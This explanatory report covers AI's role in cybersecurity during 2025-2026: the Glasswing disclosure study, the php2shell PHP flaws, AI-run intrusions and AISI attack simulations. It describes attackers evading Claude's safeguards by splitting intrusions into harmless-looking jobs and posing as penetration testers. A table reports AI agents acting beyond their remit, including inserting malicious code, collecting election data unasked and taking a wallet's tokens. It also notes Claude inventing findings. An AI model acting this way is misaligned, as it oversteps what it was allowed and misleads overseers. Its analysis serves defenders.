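Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early access programme, offers a test of what a head start does in practice. The twelve launch partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and IBM joined in May. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares these 13 organisations with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from using any of its models. The Chinese firms had AI tools too, but weaker ones. On a set of 898 real vulnerabilities, Mythos wrote working exploits for 157, while GPT-5.5, OpenAI's strongest public model at the time, wrote them for 120.

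Mosk counted the vulnerabilities that each firm disclosed per month, from six months before the launch to six months after. The estimate is the growth in disclosures at Glasswing firms minus the growth at Chinese firms, so anything that raised both groups in the same proportion cancels out. The difference is 0.784 on a logarithmic scale, so disclosures at Glasswing firms grew by a factor of about 2.2 (e^0.784) relative to the Chinese firms. Before the launch, the average Glasswing firm disclosed 29 vulnerabilities a month, and the estimate implies about 36 more. Mosk also ran the same comparison for a pretend launch one year earlier and, as expected, found no effect.

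The result depends somewhat on the comparison group. The Glasswing firms' disclosures grew by only about 40 per cent relative to those of 26 large firms from outside China. These firms resemble the Glasswing firms more closely, but some of them may have received access when Anthropic expanded the programme in June, so Mosk could follow them only until May. The effect measured against Chinese firms was also smaller in those early months, which probably explains part of the difference between the two estimates.

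The additional flaws were mainly of kinds other than memory corruption. Disclosures of memory flaws rose by about 90 per cent, while disclosures of other flaws, including missing authorisation checks and other mistakes that no automatic test can confirm, rose by about 115 per cent. This is good for defenders because most of the zero-days Charrier and colleagues counted for 2025 were not memory corruption either.

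It is less clear how much of the increase came from Mythos. The firms' own teams found about 32 vulnerabilities per month after the launch, up from 4, but that rise accounts for only about a third of the additional disclosures. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, and independent researchers didn't have access to the model. Publicly available AI tools may explain some of those reports.

Mosk also found that the probability that a Glasswing firm's vulnerability was already under attack when the firm disclosed it fell by about 70 per cent relative to Chinese firms. The number of zero-days stayed at about four per month for all 13 firms together, so the fall does not show that Mythos found most of them before attackers could use them.

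The explanation is that additional disclosures dilute the share. Before the launch, the 13 firms disclosed about 377 vulnerabilities per month (13 × 29), and four zero-days are 1.1 per cent of that. With another 468 disclosures (13 × 36), the same four are 0.5 per cent. The share falls by more than half even though attackers exploit just as many zero-days as before. Mosk makes this point and calls the decline "suggestive rather than established".

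A real benefit might not be visible yet, because attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September before Mythos was available to anyone. With so few cases, Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall. Attacks on Chinese products also tend to come to light months later, which makes the comparison with Chinese firms harder. The study does show that attackers didn't quickly exploit the additional flaws that firms disclosed, though there was a real danger that they would.

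The firms kept up with repairs, at least for the flaws they disclosed. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to pass fixes on to users. But Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month of the launch, and most of these remained undisclosed. The 13 firms disclosed about 470 additional flaws per month. At that rate, publishing 10,000 would take 21 months, so finding flaws may no longer be the slowest part of the work. Mosk also had no data on whether users installed the fixes, which is where defence failed in 2017.

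Outside researchers responded to the launch by looking for bugs in other companies' code. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer vulnerabilities there afterwards, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China. That spreads some of the benefit to companies without access to Mythos. But attackers might also shift to software whose makers don't have a strong model, and they may soon have good tools of their own. Britain's AI Security Institute, whose tests Mosk cites, found that leading Chinese models were only four to seven months behind American ones at cyber tasks.

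### From overlooked bugs to unforeseen attacks

Mythos's discoveries seem to support Yudkowsky's argument as well. A model that finds a flaw every expert missed for 27 years may seem to think of things that people can't, which would suggest that a stronger model will invent kinds of attack that nobody has imagined. Carlini and colleagues come close to making the first of these claims when they write that the FFmpeg flaw "points to the qualitative difference that advanced language models provide".

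But people can overlook flaws they are capable of finding. A programmer can understand the OpenBSD mistake within minutes of having it pointed out. It survived because few people had time to examine every line with suspicion, and those who looked at it may have assumed that others had already checked it. Carlini and colleagues give the same explanation for the FreeBSD flaw, noting that the model can search even the files people skip because they assume somebody has checked them. The model's advantage here is patience and numbers, as people worried about scale would expect. Rowhammer was a different kind of discovery. The code was correct, so reading more of it would never have revealed the problem. Someone had to question whether memory changes only when a program writes to it.

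Two large searches found no new attack class, but they were poorly suited to finding one, so their results are weak evidence that AI cannot do so. Anthropic's researchers concentrated on memory corruption partly because a tool could confirm it, and that tool recognises only the kinds of violation its designers already knew about. If Mythos had found an unknown kind of attack, nothing would have flagged it. The searches also covered only software, whereas Rowhammer and Spectre came from hardware.

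It would be difficult to test a model's inventiveness directly, because a model that has read about Spectre could reproduce the idea from recall. Carlini and colleagues had a similar problem. They couldn't be sure that success with old bugs was more than recall, so they turned to zero-days. One possible test would be to train a model only on texts written before 2014, give it some ordinary memory modules to experiment on, and see whether it discovers Rowhammer.

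## The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP, a programming language for web servers, runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites, according to Lake's (2026) Fortune article *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*. On 21 October 2026, six months after Anthropic announced Mythos, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI. The flaws, CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619, became known together as php2shell. Either could let a stranger run code on a web server without a password.

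### Two memory errors

PHP limits the memory it uses to answer each visitor's request and stops any request that goes over the limit. The PHP Foundation, the non-profit that pays for much of the work on the language, describes the first flaw in its statement *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). A request could reach the limit while PHP was still filling in some of its internal data. PHP would later treat the half-finished data as complete and corrupt its own memory. In one common server set-up, this could happen before any of the website's own code ran, so even perfectly written website code gave no protection.

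The second flaw was a use-after-free, meaning that PHP could use memory it had already released. A fatal error could leave PHP holding a reference to memory from an earlier request, and PHP might then follow that reference while serving a later visitor.

Both flaws are therefore memory corruption, a known class. Code throughout PHP relied on being able to finish what it was doing after it asked for memory, and the first flaw broke that assumption. The fix, which lets the code finish before PHP stops the request, changed 390 files, according to Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*. Defenders had known since 2004 that this part of PHP could fail in this way, so the flaw did not reveal a hidden assumption. *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities*, by Calif, the security firm that reported the first flaw, recounts that the researcher Stefan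 Esser found that year that attackers could remotely exploit PHP's handling of its memory limit. Esser considered that flaw too dangerous to publish an exploit.

### What PHP's developers knew

Reports differ on how old the first flaw is. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives its age as 14 years, which fits a rumour that the flaw went back to PHP 5.4, released in 2012. Daubois found the same mechanism in PHP 5.3, released in 2009, but had not seen anyone exploit a version that old.

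Accounts of what happened in 2024 differ too. Calif writes that outside auditors rediscovered the problem that year. According to the PHP Foundation, one of its own contracted developers noticed the first signs while fixing a different problem the auditors had reported. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) states that officials then took no action, which is too harsh. The security team developed several competing fixes, but each would have broken existing software, given attackers a new way to crash servers, or required changes to many add-ons that other people maintain. The team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months, a delay the foundation calls "a structural failure".

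The team had suspected that the flaw might be exploitable, but nobody could show how, and other bugs had a clear impact. In 2026, researchers using AI showed how to exploit it. Software projects have long lists of old bugs that might be dangerous but that nobody has managed to exploit, and attackers can read many of these lists. If AI makes the bugs much easier to check, some will turn out to be serious.

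### Several discoveries of the same flaw

Calif began examining PHP on 30 July 2026 as part of an OpenAI programme that connects security researchers with open-source projects. It used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. Calif didn't expect to find anything critical, because others had already audited PHP extensively with AI. The PHP Foundation had arranged a scan with Mythos earlier in the year. But within days, after asking questions based on Esser's old findings, Calif had the first parts of an attack.

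Calif reported the flaw on 11 August. OpenAI reported the same underlying mistake the same day, and the cloud security company Wiz reported further ways to attack it on 24 August. Calif was using OpenAI's model in OpenAI's programme, so the two may have found the same flaw partly because they used similar tools. Wiz's findings are better evidence that the flaw had become easy to find, because Wiz discovered both flaws on its own.

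Dan Lorenc, a co-founder of the software security company Chainguard, wrote that one of the original researchers told the company on Friday 16 October that something was coming in PHP. That night, Lorenc's team gave a leading AI model the instruction "find bad vulnerabilities in PHP", and it found the same flaw as the researchers. Mowshowitz quotes this part of Lorenc's account. The instruction was short, but the model was running inside software that the team had built for such searches. It produced several findings, and the team did not know which ones mattered until it saw the original report on Saturday.

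Simultaneous discoveries were likely because researchers had access to new models of similar ability, PHP was an obvious target, and public documents going back to 2004 contained hints about where to look. Lorenc's team also knew there was something to find, and such knowledge can make a search much cheaper. Suppose a thorough scan of one project costs $10,000 and an attacker considers 200 projects worth attacking. Scanning them all would cost $2 million, but a rumour that identified the right project would reduce that to $10,000.

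This weakens the embargo, the usual agreement to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready. An embargo used to work if everyone kept the details to themselves, but now just knowing that a project is preparing an urgent fix may give away too much. Even if nothing leaks, someone else may find the flaw before the fix is ready. Suppose 50 teams are scanning PHP and each has a 2 per cent chance per month of finding the flaw. The chance that none of them finds it is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent, within one month and 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent, within two. When many teams find the same flaws, attackers have fewer secret ones to use, but defenders can't count on having much time to prepare a fix.

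PHP's developers had 71 days between Calif's report and the release, and they did not finish the final version of the fix until 18 October. A small, rushed change might have left part of the problem in place or broken websites.

### How the embargo broke

PHP's developers had planned to release the fix on Thursday 22 October. At around 15:00 UTC on Tuesday, the two CVE numbers began circulating online. According to Daubois, an anonymous post on the forum Hacker News soon disappeared but survived in screenshots, a picture of an exploit tool leaked, and the security company watchTowr publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. The developers brought the release forward to 14:00 UTC on Wednesday.

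Lorenc's company then shipped repaired versions of PHP before the new deadline. Mowshowitz writes that the embargo broke more than six hours early, while the PHP Foundation says two days early. Both can be right because they measure from different deadlines. The EU's cybersecurity agency said in a statement that the official fixes came out at 13:40 UTC, according to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026).

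The leak gave attackers a useful hint and defenders bad advice. The most widely shared suggestion was to switch off a feature unrelated to the more serious flaw. None of the articles Daubois had read mentioned the temporary measure that the official advisory recommended first. Rumours also put the severity at the maximum of 10, when the official score was 9.2, but that error did little harm because people needed to act urgently either way.

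OpenAI has since proposed a five-stage plan for handling flaws that AI finds, under which a project's maintainers decide who learns about a flaw first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). Such a plan could reduce leaks, but it can't prevent someone else from finding the same flaw.

### Attacks and confirmed harm

The first known attack came before the leak, on 17 October, when someone tried to exploit php2shell on a decoy server that Amazon runs to attract attackers. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon as saying that it is unclear how the attacker knew about the flaws. The attacker may have heard about them from someone inside the embargo or found them independently, and Lorenc's experience makes the second explanation quite plausible. Amazon saw more attempts from 02:00 UTC on 21 October, apparently by several attackers, but could not tell whether any of these attempts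 would have worked on a real website. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the fixes came out.

CISA said on 21 October that it had not yet seen anyone exploit the flaws. On 26 October it added both to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be exploiting and ordered civilian federal agencies to fix their systems by 29 October.

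GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counts 209,276 exploit attempts by 28 October, from 414 internet addresses, against a security company's network of decoys. Only two succeeded, both from the same address. That ratio, roughly one in 105,000, doesn't measure how often the exploit works, since an attempt against a decoy that isn't vulnerable can't succeed. But it does show that the number of attempts is a poor measure of harm.

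Other decoys gave similar results. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful break-ins on unpatched servers, but had set them up to make the attack easy, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. At that point nobody had publicly confirmed a successful attack on a real organisation. The security company Palo Alto Networks had linked php2shell to a break-in at a European government agency, but withdrew the statement two days later because it couldn't confirm the connection.

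The most serious confirmed case involved only 25 servers, some of which belonged to an organisation linked to the US government. Researchers at the security company Dream found evidence on 25 October that a campaign, apparently Chinese and assisted by AI, had taken full control of the servers. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports 24 compromised firewalls in four countries. This is probably the same campaign, and the counts may differ because one of the machines was not a firewall.

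The attackers combined php2shell with a second exploit for the core of the operating system. PHP usually runs with limited rights, so php2shell alone gives an attacker only limited access to the machine. Attackers who started with no access can then use local privilege escalation flaws, such as the 948 that OpenAI found in Linux.

Much of the web was vulnerable, but there was little damage, partly because the exploit was unreliable. It needs several requests to reach the same PHP process in order, and on a busy website other visitors' requests interrupt that sequence. An unreliable exploit also makes a worm spread more slowly. If each of Code Red's attempts on a vulnerable server had worked only one time in a hundred, its *K* would have been 0.018 instead of 1.8, and in the early stages the number of infected servers would have doubled every 39 hours instead of every 23 minutes.

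Better methods may remove that protection, as they removed the early limits on Spectre. The security company Trail of Bits has an unpublished exploit that, according to its chief executive, Dan Guido, works on ordinary servers under heavy load and gives full control of the machine. By the time attackers have such methods, though, many of the servers will have the patch.

### What "Black October" included

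People began to call the month "Black October". The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) describes a Reddit thread with more than 1,300 upvotes in which one user called the previous 48 hours the most serious in the history of cybersecurity. The thread also included a graph of the rising number of CVEs, which count disclosed flaws whether or not anyone has attacked them. WannaCry did far more known damage in the 48 hours in which it spread.

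The incidents that people grouped under the label have little in common, and several did not involve AI as far as anyone has reported.

| Incident | What happened | Reported role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| php2shell | Emergency repairs across much of the web, and about 25 confirmed victims' machines | Researchers found the flaws with it, and one group of attackers apparently used it |
| GitLab (The Daily Dot) | The company fixed a critical flaw in its software development platform | None |
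| AOMEI Backupper (The Daily Dot) | Attackers sent malware through a backup program's update servers between April and July | None |
| Georgia election data (Lake) | A Claude model collected vote totals from a public state website | The model did this without being asked, but bypassed no barrier |
| UK AI Security Institute test (Lake) | In July, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into an unrelated project, whose maintainers refused it | The agent acted against the rules of its test |
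| Cryptocurrency wallet (Lake) | An OpenAI agent took tokens of little value from a wallet it didn't own | The agent did this to finish a coding task |

Lake also describes a campaign, begun in late September, in which a hacker used an AI agent built for security testing. At least two of the incidents in the table happened months earlier and only became public in the autumn, so counting them all as part of "Black October" exaggerates how much happened at once. The incidents in which AI agents broke rules are worrying for other reasons, but they did very little damage.

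### Repairs within hours, and what they cost

Many defenders reacted quickly. About six hours after the release, Stewart (2026) announced in *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* that every WordPress.com site was safe. The hosting company DreamHost also updated its whole network. Because these companies run many websites, a few technical teams could protect people who had never heard of the flaws.

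The Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, had a harder job because PHP's developers released fixes only for versions 8.2 to 8.5, and it ran older ones. After seeing attacks, the archive's staff took the site offline and used Claude to adapt the fixes to their versions. They tested the adapted fixes with simulated attacks run by other AI models, and the site was back online within a day. By contrast, hospitals with unsupported software in 2017 had to wait for Microsoft to help them.

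This is good evidence that AI can help defenders adapt and test a known repair within hours, but it doesn't show that AI can design one as quickly. The original fix took more than two months, and the PHP Foundation says that a person works on every patch. AI has also added to the security team's work. Between 1 July and mid-October, the team reviewed more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, and published only 15 CVEs. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Fortune that AI has made old flaws cheaper to find and exploit while defence has not sped up. The PHP case supports his claim about defence when it comes to designing repairs, but not installing them at large hosting companies.

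Mowshowitz compares php2shell to the Y2K bug, which caused little damage after years of preparation. The comparison is fair, but good preparation and an exaggerated threat can look the same afterwards. There was some of each here, since friendly researchers found the flaws early enough to give defenders ten weeks, and the exploit was less reliable than people feared. If a criminal group had found the flaws first and spent those weeks making a reliable exploit, defenders would have had to design the fix during the attack.

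In response, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, Greig reports, and the forum 4chan let visitors read but not post. One of PHP's developers published the final changes at 6:30 in the morning after four hours of sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026). *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that somebody disclosed another serious PHP flaw two days after the release, and that the developers scheduled a fix for 19 November. For almost four weeks, attackers could therefore read about the flaw while website owners had no official fix. The November update fixed seven critical flaws. One was a use-after-free that remained because the October fix for the second php2shell flaw was incomplete, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-129182* (2026). This flaw affects only the newest version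 of PHP, and only in certain configurations.

Patching in a hurry can also break systems that no attacker has touched. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the US director of national intelligence had attributed an outage at the NSA to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Nobody has connected that outage to PHP. Testing a patch for a week leaves an organisation vulnerable for that week, but installing it immediately risks an outage. Either risk is tolerable with one urgent patch a year, but if AI finds enough serious flaws to require one every few days, patching could become a significant source of disruption even if attackers never use most of the flaws.

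## AI-run intrusions with ordinary tools

In php2shell, researchers used AI mainly to find a flaw, which is only one part of an intrusion. An attacker also has to choose targets, get into their networks, move from one computer to the next and work out what is worth stealing. Since 2025, AI systems have done much of this work in real attacks, mostly using methods and tools that security professionals know well.

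### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the group as Chinese and state-sponsored. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

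The attackers built software that split each intrusion into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave these to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also pretended to work for security firms that were testing defences. People chose the targets and approved the main steps before Claude took them, such as exploiting a flaw or using stolen passwords to go deeper into a network.

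Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The company inferred this from the pattern and speed of the requests, which reached several operations per second, but it isn't clear what the percentage measures. Two examples in the report are easier to interpret. In one, Claude spent one to four hours mapping a target's systems, finding a flaw and exploiting it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on the same job. Together, the two stages took seven to thirty minutes of human work, not counting the time the attackers spent building their software, which could have been considerable.

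The flaw in the first example was a server-side request forgery, a well-known type of flaw in which an attacker gets a server to send requests, often to internal systems that outsiders can't reach. The tools were mostly open-source programs that professional testers use, such as network scanners and password crackers. Anthropic found little custom malware or advanced exploit development. The group did build its own software to connect these tools to Claude.

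Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check all its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this case, since Anthropic is the only source for most of it. The company named no victims and didn't publish the internet addresses or other technical traces that outsiders would need to check its account. It also recommends Claude as a defence against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in how people see the case. But the report includes facts that an advertisement would probably leave out, such as the low success rate and the way the attackers fooled Anthropic's own model.

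If "a handful" means five, the attackers broke into about one target in six. Nobody knows how many a skilled human team would have broken into, so the campaign doesn't show that AI made the attackers more successful. It is better evidence that AI let a few people work on many targets at once.

### A zero-day with signs of AI authorship

The flaws in the espionage campaign may have been easy ones, but criminals in another case seem to have used AI to find a zero-day. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes an exploit for a popular open-source tool that administrators use to manage computers through a web page. The tool offered two-factor login, which asks for a password and then a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The exploit skipped the second proof by using a fixed exception that the developer had written into the program. An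 attacker still needed a valid password.

Exploiting a flaw like this doesn't cause a crash, because the program runs as written, so fuzzing is a poor way to find it. Someone has to read the code, work out what the developer intended and notice that the exception contradicts it. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the best language models are increasingly good at this, although they still struggle with the complicated access rules of large companies. Mistaken exceptions in login checks are a class of flaw that security engineers have long known about.

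Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped find the flaw and write the exploit, though it doesn't believe the model was its own, Gemini. The exploit was a short program full of explanatory notes, laid out like a textbook example, with detailed help menus and a severity score that the model had apparently invented. These features are good signs that AI wrote the program but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code.

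The criminals planned to use the exploit against many systems at once. Google warned the tool's maker and writes that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that errors in the criminals' implementation had probably interfered with the exploit, so the attack might have partly failed anyway.

Google found that most attackers use AI mainly for research and solving technical problems, as other users do. But some use it on a larger scale. APT45, a group that Google links to North Korea, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. Google believes this gave the group a collection of exploits that would have been impractical to manage without AI. With N-days, attackers may therefore gain more from having many exploits ready to use than from any single one.

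### Looking for unlocked doors in Japan

In October 2026, after a series of Japanese organisations had announced data leaks, the security company Trend Micro investigated whether AI was involved. Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* ("Not only ARTEX", 2026) examines three sets of servers that attackers had used against Japan. (ARTEX is an AI hacking tool that attackers had already used in Japan and South Korea.) The attackers had left the servers exposed, so the researchers could read their target lists, results and command histories, which are much more direct evidence of AI involvement than the style of a program.

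In the most automated of the three operations, someone used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source tool intended for security testing. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) explains that the tool divided the work among 44 AI agents, which handled everything from searching for weak points to stealing data and writing reports. It also produced fake login pages in Japanese. Within a short period it tested at least 19 identifiable organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan, and wrote up each one in the same format. The figure of 19 counts every organisation tested, whether or not the tool broke in.

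A person led the second operation and used a language model to speed up planning and write tools. One victim had left a server for map data online with its default password. The attacker stole land records, Windows passwords and emails. In the third operation, an experienced attacker used AI only to develop tools and scripts, then attacked network equipment using published flaws and passwords found in configuration files. That attacker ran at least six campaigns between January and October. There is no evidence that the same people were behind all three operations, and nobody knows which AI models the attackers used.

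The use of such tools has spread quickly. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reports that investigators found about 1,000 suspicious servers active since October. Most ran tools such as ARTEX to search for weaknesses and steal configuration files. Ken Sajo, an analyst quoted there, considers these attacks an early stage and expects more sophisticated ones. As with the attempts against php2shell, though, the number of servers doesn't measure how many attacks succeed.

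### Tests on simulated networks

Real attacks are hard to compare because the targets differ and the attackers don't publish their failures. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, avoids both problems by letting models attack networks it has built. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to take it over completely, which takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

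AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had used to find thousands of bugs, was the first to complete the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Newer models and versions have since done better, and AISI has built harder networks.

| Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks |
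|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The results for the newer version of Mythos come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Ten attempts is a small sample, so part of the rise from three to six could be chance. Cooling Tower simulates a network with industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos failed there because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its failure is little evidence about its ability to attack industrial controls.

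The most important limitation of The Last Ones is that its network has no staff or software looking for intruders, and a model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. To use invented numbers, if defenders had an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing each step, they would notice a 32-step attack 81 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95^32). With a 1 per cent chance per step, this would fall to 28 per cent. Defenders also make it harder to try again. A model that succeeds in three out of ten attempts has an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five (1 − 0.7^5), but only if the first failure doesn't alert anyone. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks after someone had given it access.

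Results from Zero Energy, a tougher test, weaken that reassurance. It simulates a company that does sensitive research, with separate networks for office work, administration and research, and software that watches individual computers for malicious activity. AISI didn't plant a route through it, but both OpenAI models tested solved it in every completed run, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 such runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The five hours in that title was not typical. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). Without human help, the models designed experiments, combined what they learned from different systems,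 and built or repaired their own tools.

Zero Energy still lacked some defenses that a well-run company would have. It had no security staff or AI system to respond to an alarm. The models' goal was to obtain an administrator's password hash, but a Windows feature that helps protect login details was off for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also let a model reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers, a step AISI had meant to require. OpenAI's usual safeguards against misuse were disabled, so an ordinary customer might not get the same help.

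The security firm Irregular got a less alarming result for one of the same models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against "fully hardened" ones. AISI also calls Zero Energy hardened, so the two organisations probably mean different levels of protection. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on Irregular's individual tests of network attacks but only 52 per cent on tests of avoiding detection, where the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 per cent. The models are evidently improving faster at breaking in than at avoiding detection, which helps companies that watch their networks closely.

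### Three claims in "nothing new"

Analysts at TrendAI, Trend Micro's business division, write of the attacks on Japan that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors", and add that the kinds of weakness attackers look for have not changed, according to The Hacker News. *Three Japan-Focused Cyberattacks Show How Hackers Use AI* (Paganini, 2026) also stresses the attackers' reliance on old systems and weak security. Even Anthropic, which calls the case it reported a fundamental shift, attributes the attackers' abilities to "orchestration of commodity resources rather than technical innovation".

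As far as anyone has reported, none of the real intrusions described above used a new attack class. It does not follow that defenders' existing controls would have worked, or that the risk has not grown.

Existing controls would probably have stopped many of the attacks in Japan. The owner of the map server could have changed the default password, and companies could have installed fixes for the published flaws in their network equipment. In Google's case, however, the exploit got past an existing control, two-factor login, which is meant to stop a criminal who already has the password. No patch existed until Google reported the flaw, but another familiar control, blocking strangers from the administration page, might still have protected a company. Outsiders can't judge whether existing controls would have stopped the espionage campaign, because Anthropic doesn't explain how most of the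 successful intrusions began.

A control that would have worked also has to be in place and act in time. Hospitals could have stopped WannaCry in 2017 with a free patch, but many hadn't installed it. The speed of attacks is a newer problem. If GPT-6.2 Astra started an attack like the one on Zero Energy at 6 p.m., its median run would end shortly before 9:30 the next morning. At a company whose security staff work office hours, a working alarm might go off all night with no one there to respond.

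The claim that the risk has not grown is the one that matters most, and it can be false even if no attack uses a new class and every control works as well as before. Suppose a criminal group has $100,000 to spend, and a share *p* of its attempts succeed. If each attempt costs *c* dollars, the group can expect this many victims:

victims = (100,000 / c) × p

AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert 20 hours. At $100 an hour, the expert would cost $2,000 per target. An AI system might cost $200, slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in Zero Energy. The group's methods and its targets' defences are the same in every column of the table.

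| | Human expert | AI, equally successful | AI, half as successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per target | $2,000 | $200 | $200 |
| Targets attacked | 50 | 500 | 500 |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Expected victims | 1 | 10 | 5 |

In the middle column, 98 per cent of attempts still fail, but ten companies suffer a break-in instead of one. In the last column, the AI system makes things up and wastes half of its opportunities, and there are still five times as many victims as before. A low success rate is therefore poor evidence that AI attacks are harmless, unless attempts are expensive.

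Prices may fall further. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a full-length run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two did not get as far as the best models, and a low price doesn't help an attacker if every attempt fails. But anyone can download them and run them privately, so no company can notice the misuse and close the account, as Anthropic did in 2025.

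Sceptics can fairly reply that the calculation counts only the work of breaking in. Somebody also has to use the access, by reading stolen documents or negotiating a ransom. The group in Anthropic's case apparently passed its access on to other teams, which suggests that much work remained. A gang that can handle only three victims at a time won't collect ten ransoms from ten break-ins. The number of poorly defended companies is also limited, and some will improve their defences once attacks become common.

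The public evidence is stronger for a rise in attempts than in damage. Anthropic confirmed a handful of intrusions, Google may have prevented the mass attack it discovered, and the CyberStrikeAI figure counts tests. None of these cases caused anything close to the known harm of WannaCry or NotPetya. Still, TrendAI's researchers think the real change is that attackers can now try thousands of unlocked doors at once.

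Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on defence, writes in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". But security specialist Ashley Adkins writes in fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* that none of the NCSC's advice is new. The NCSC wants organisations to follow it faster, and considers a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date.

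## Whether AI has found a new kind of attack

The AI-run intrusions of 2025 and 2026 used familiar methods. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed the wider evidence, concluded that AI had mainly made existing methods of attack faster or larger in scale, and had not created new kinds. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the report, which was published in February 2026. Several discoveries since then could count as exceptions, but the strongest candidates, which come from cryptography, are not new attack classes.

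### What the February finding rests on

Bengio and colleagues relied mostly on reports of real attacks from AI companies and security firms. They judged that AI had probably contributed less than other factors to an increase in thefts of data and passwords, although some of the attackers probably could not have succeeded without it. They could not tell whether AI had enabled any attacker to carry out a substantial attack beyond their own level of skill. They also warned that part of the apparent rise in attacks might come from better detection.

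This is good evidence about what attackers were doing in 2025, but weaker evidence about what AI can discover. Attackers who can still get in through old kinds of flaw have little reason to develop new kinds of attack, as Stone argued about the zero-days of 2021. The finding also predates Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview by two months. However, a later report of real attacks fits the finding, since it describes a gain in speed with no sign of a new method. In *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, Arghire (2026) reported in November that attackers were using teams of AI agents to speed up multi-stage intrusions.

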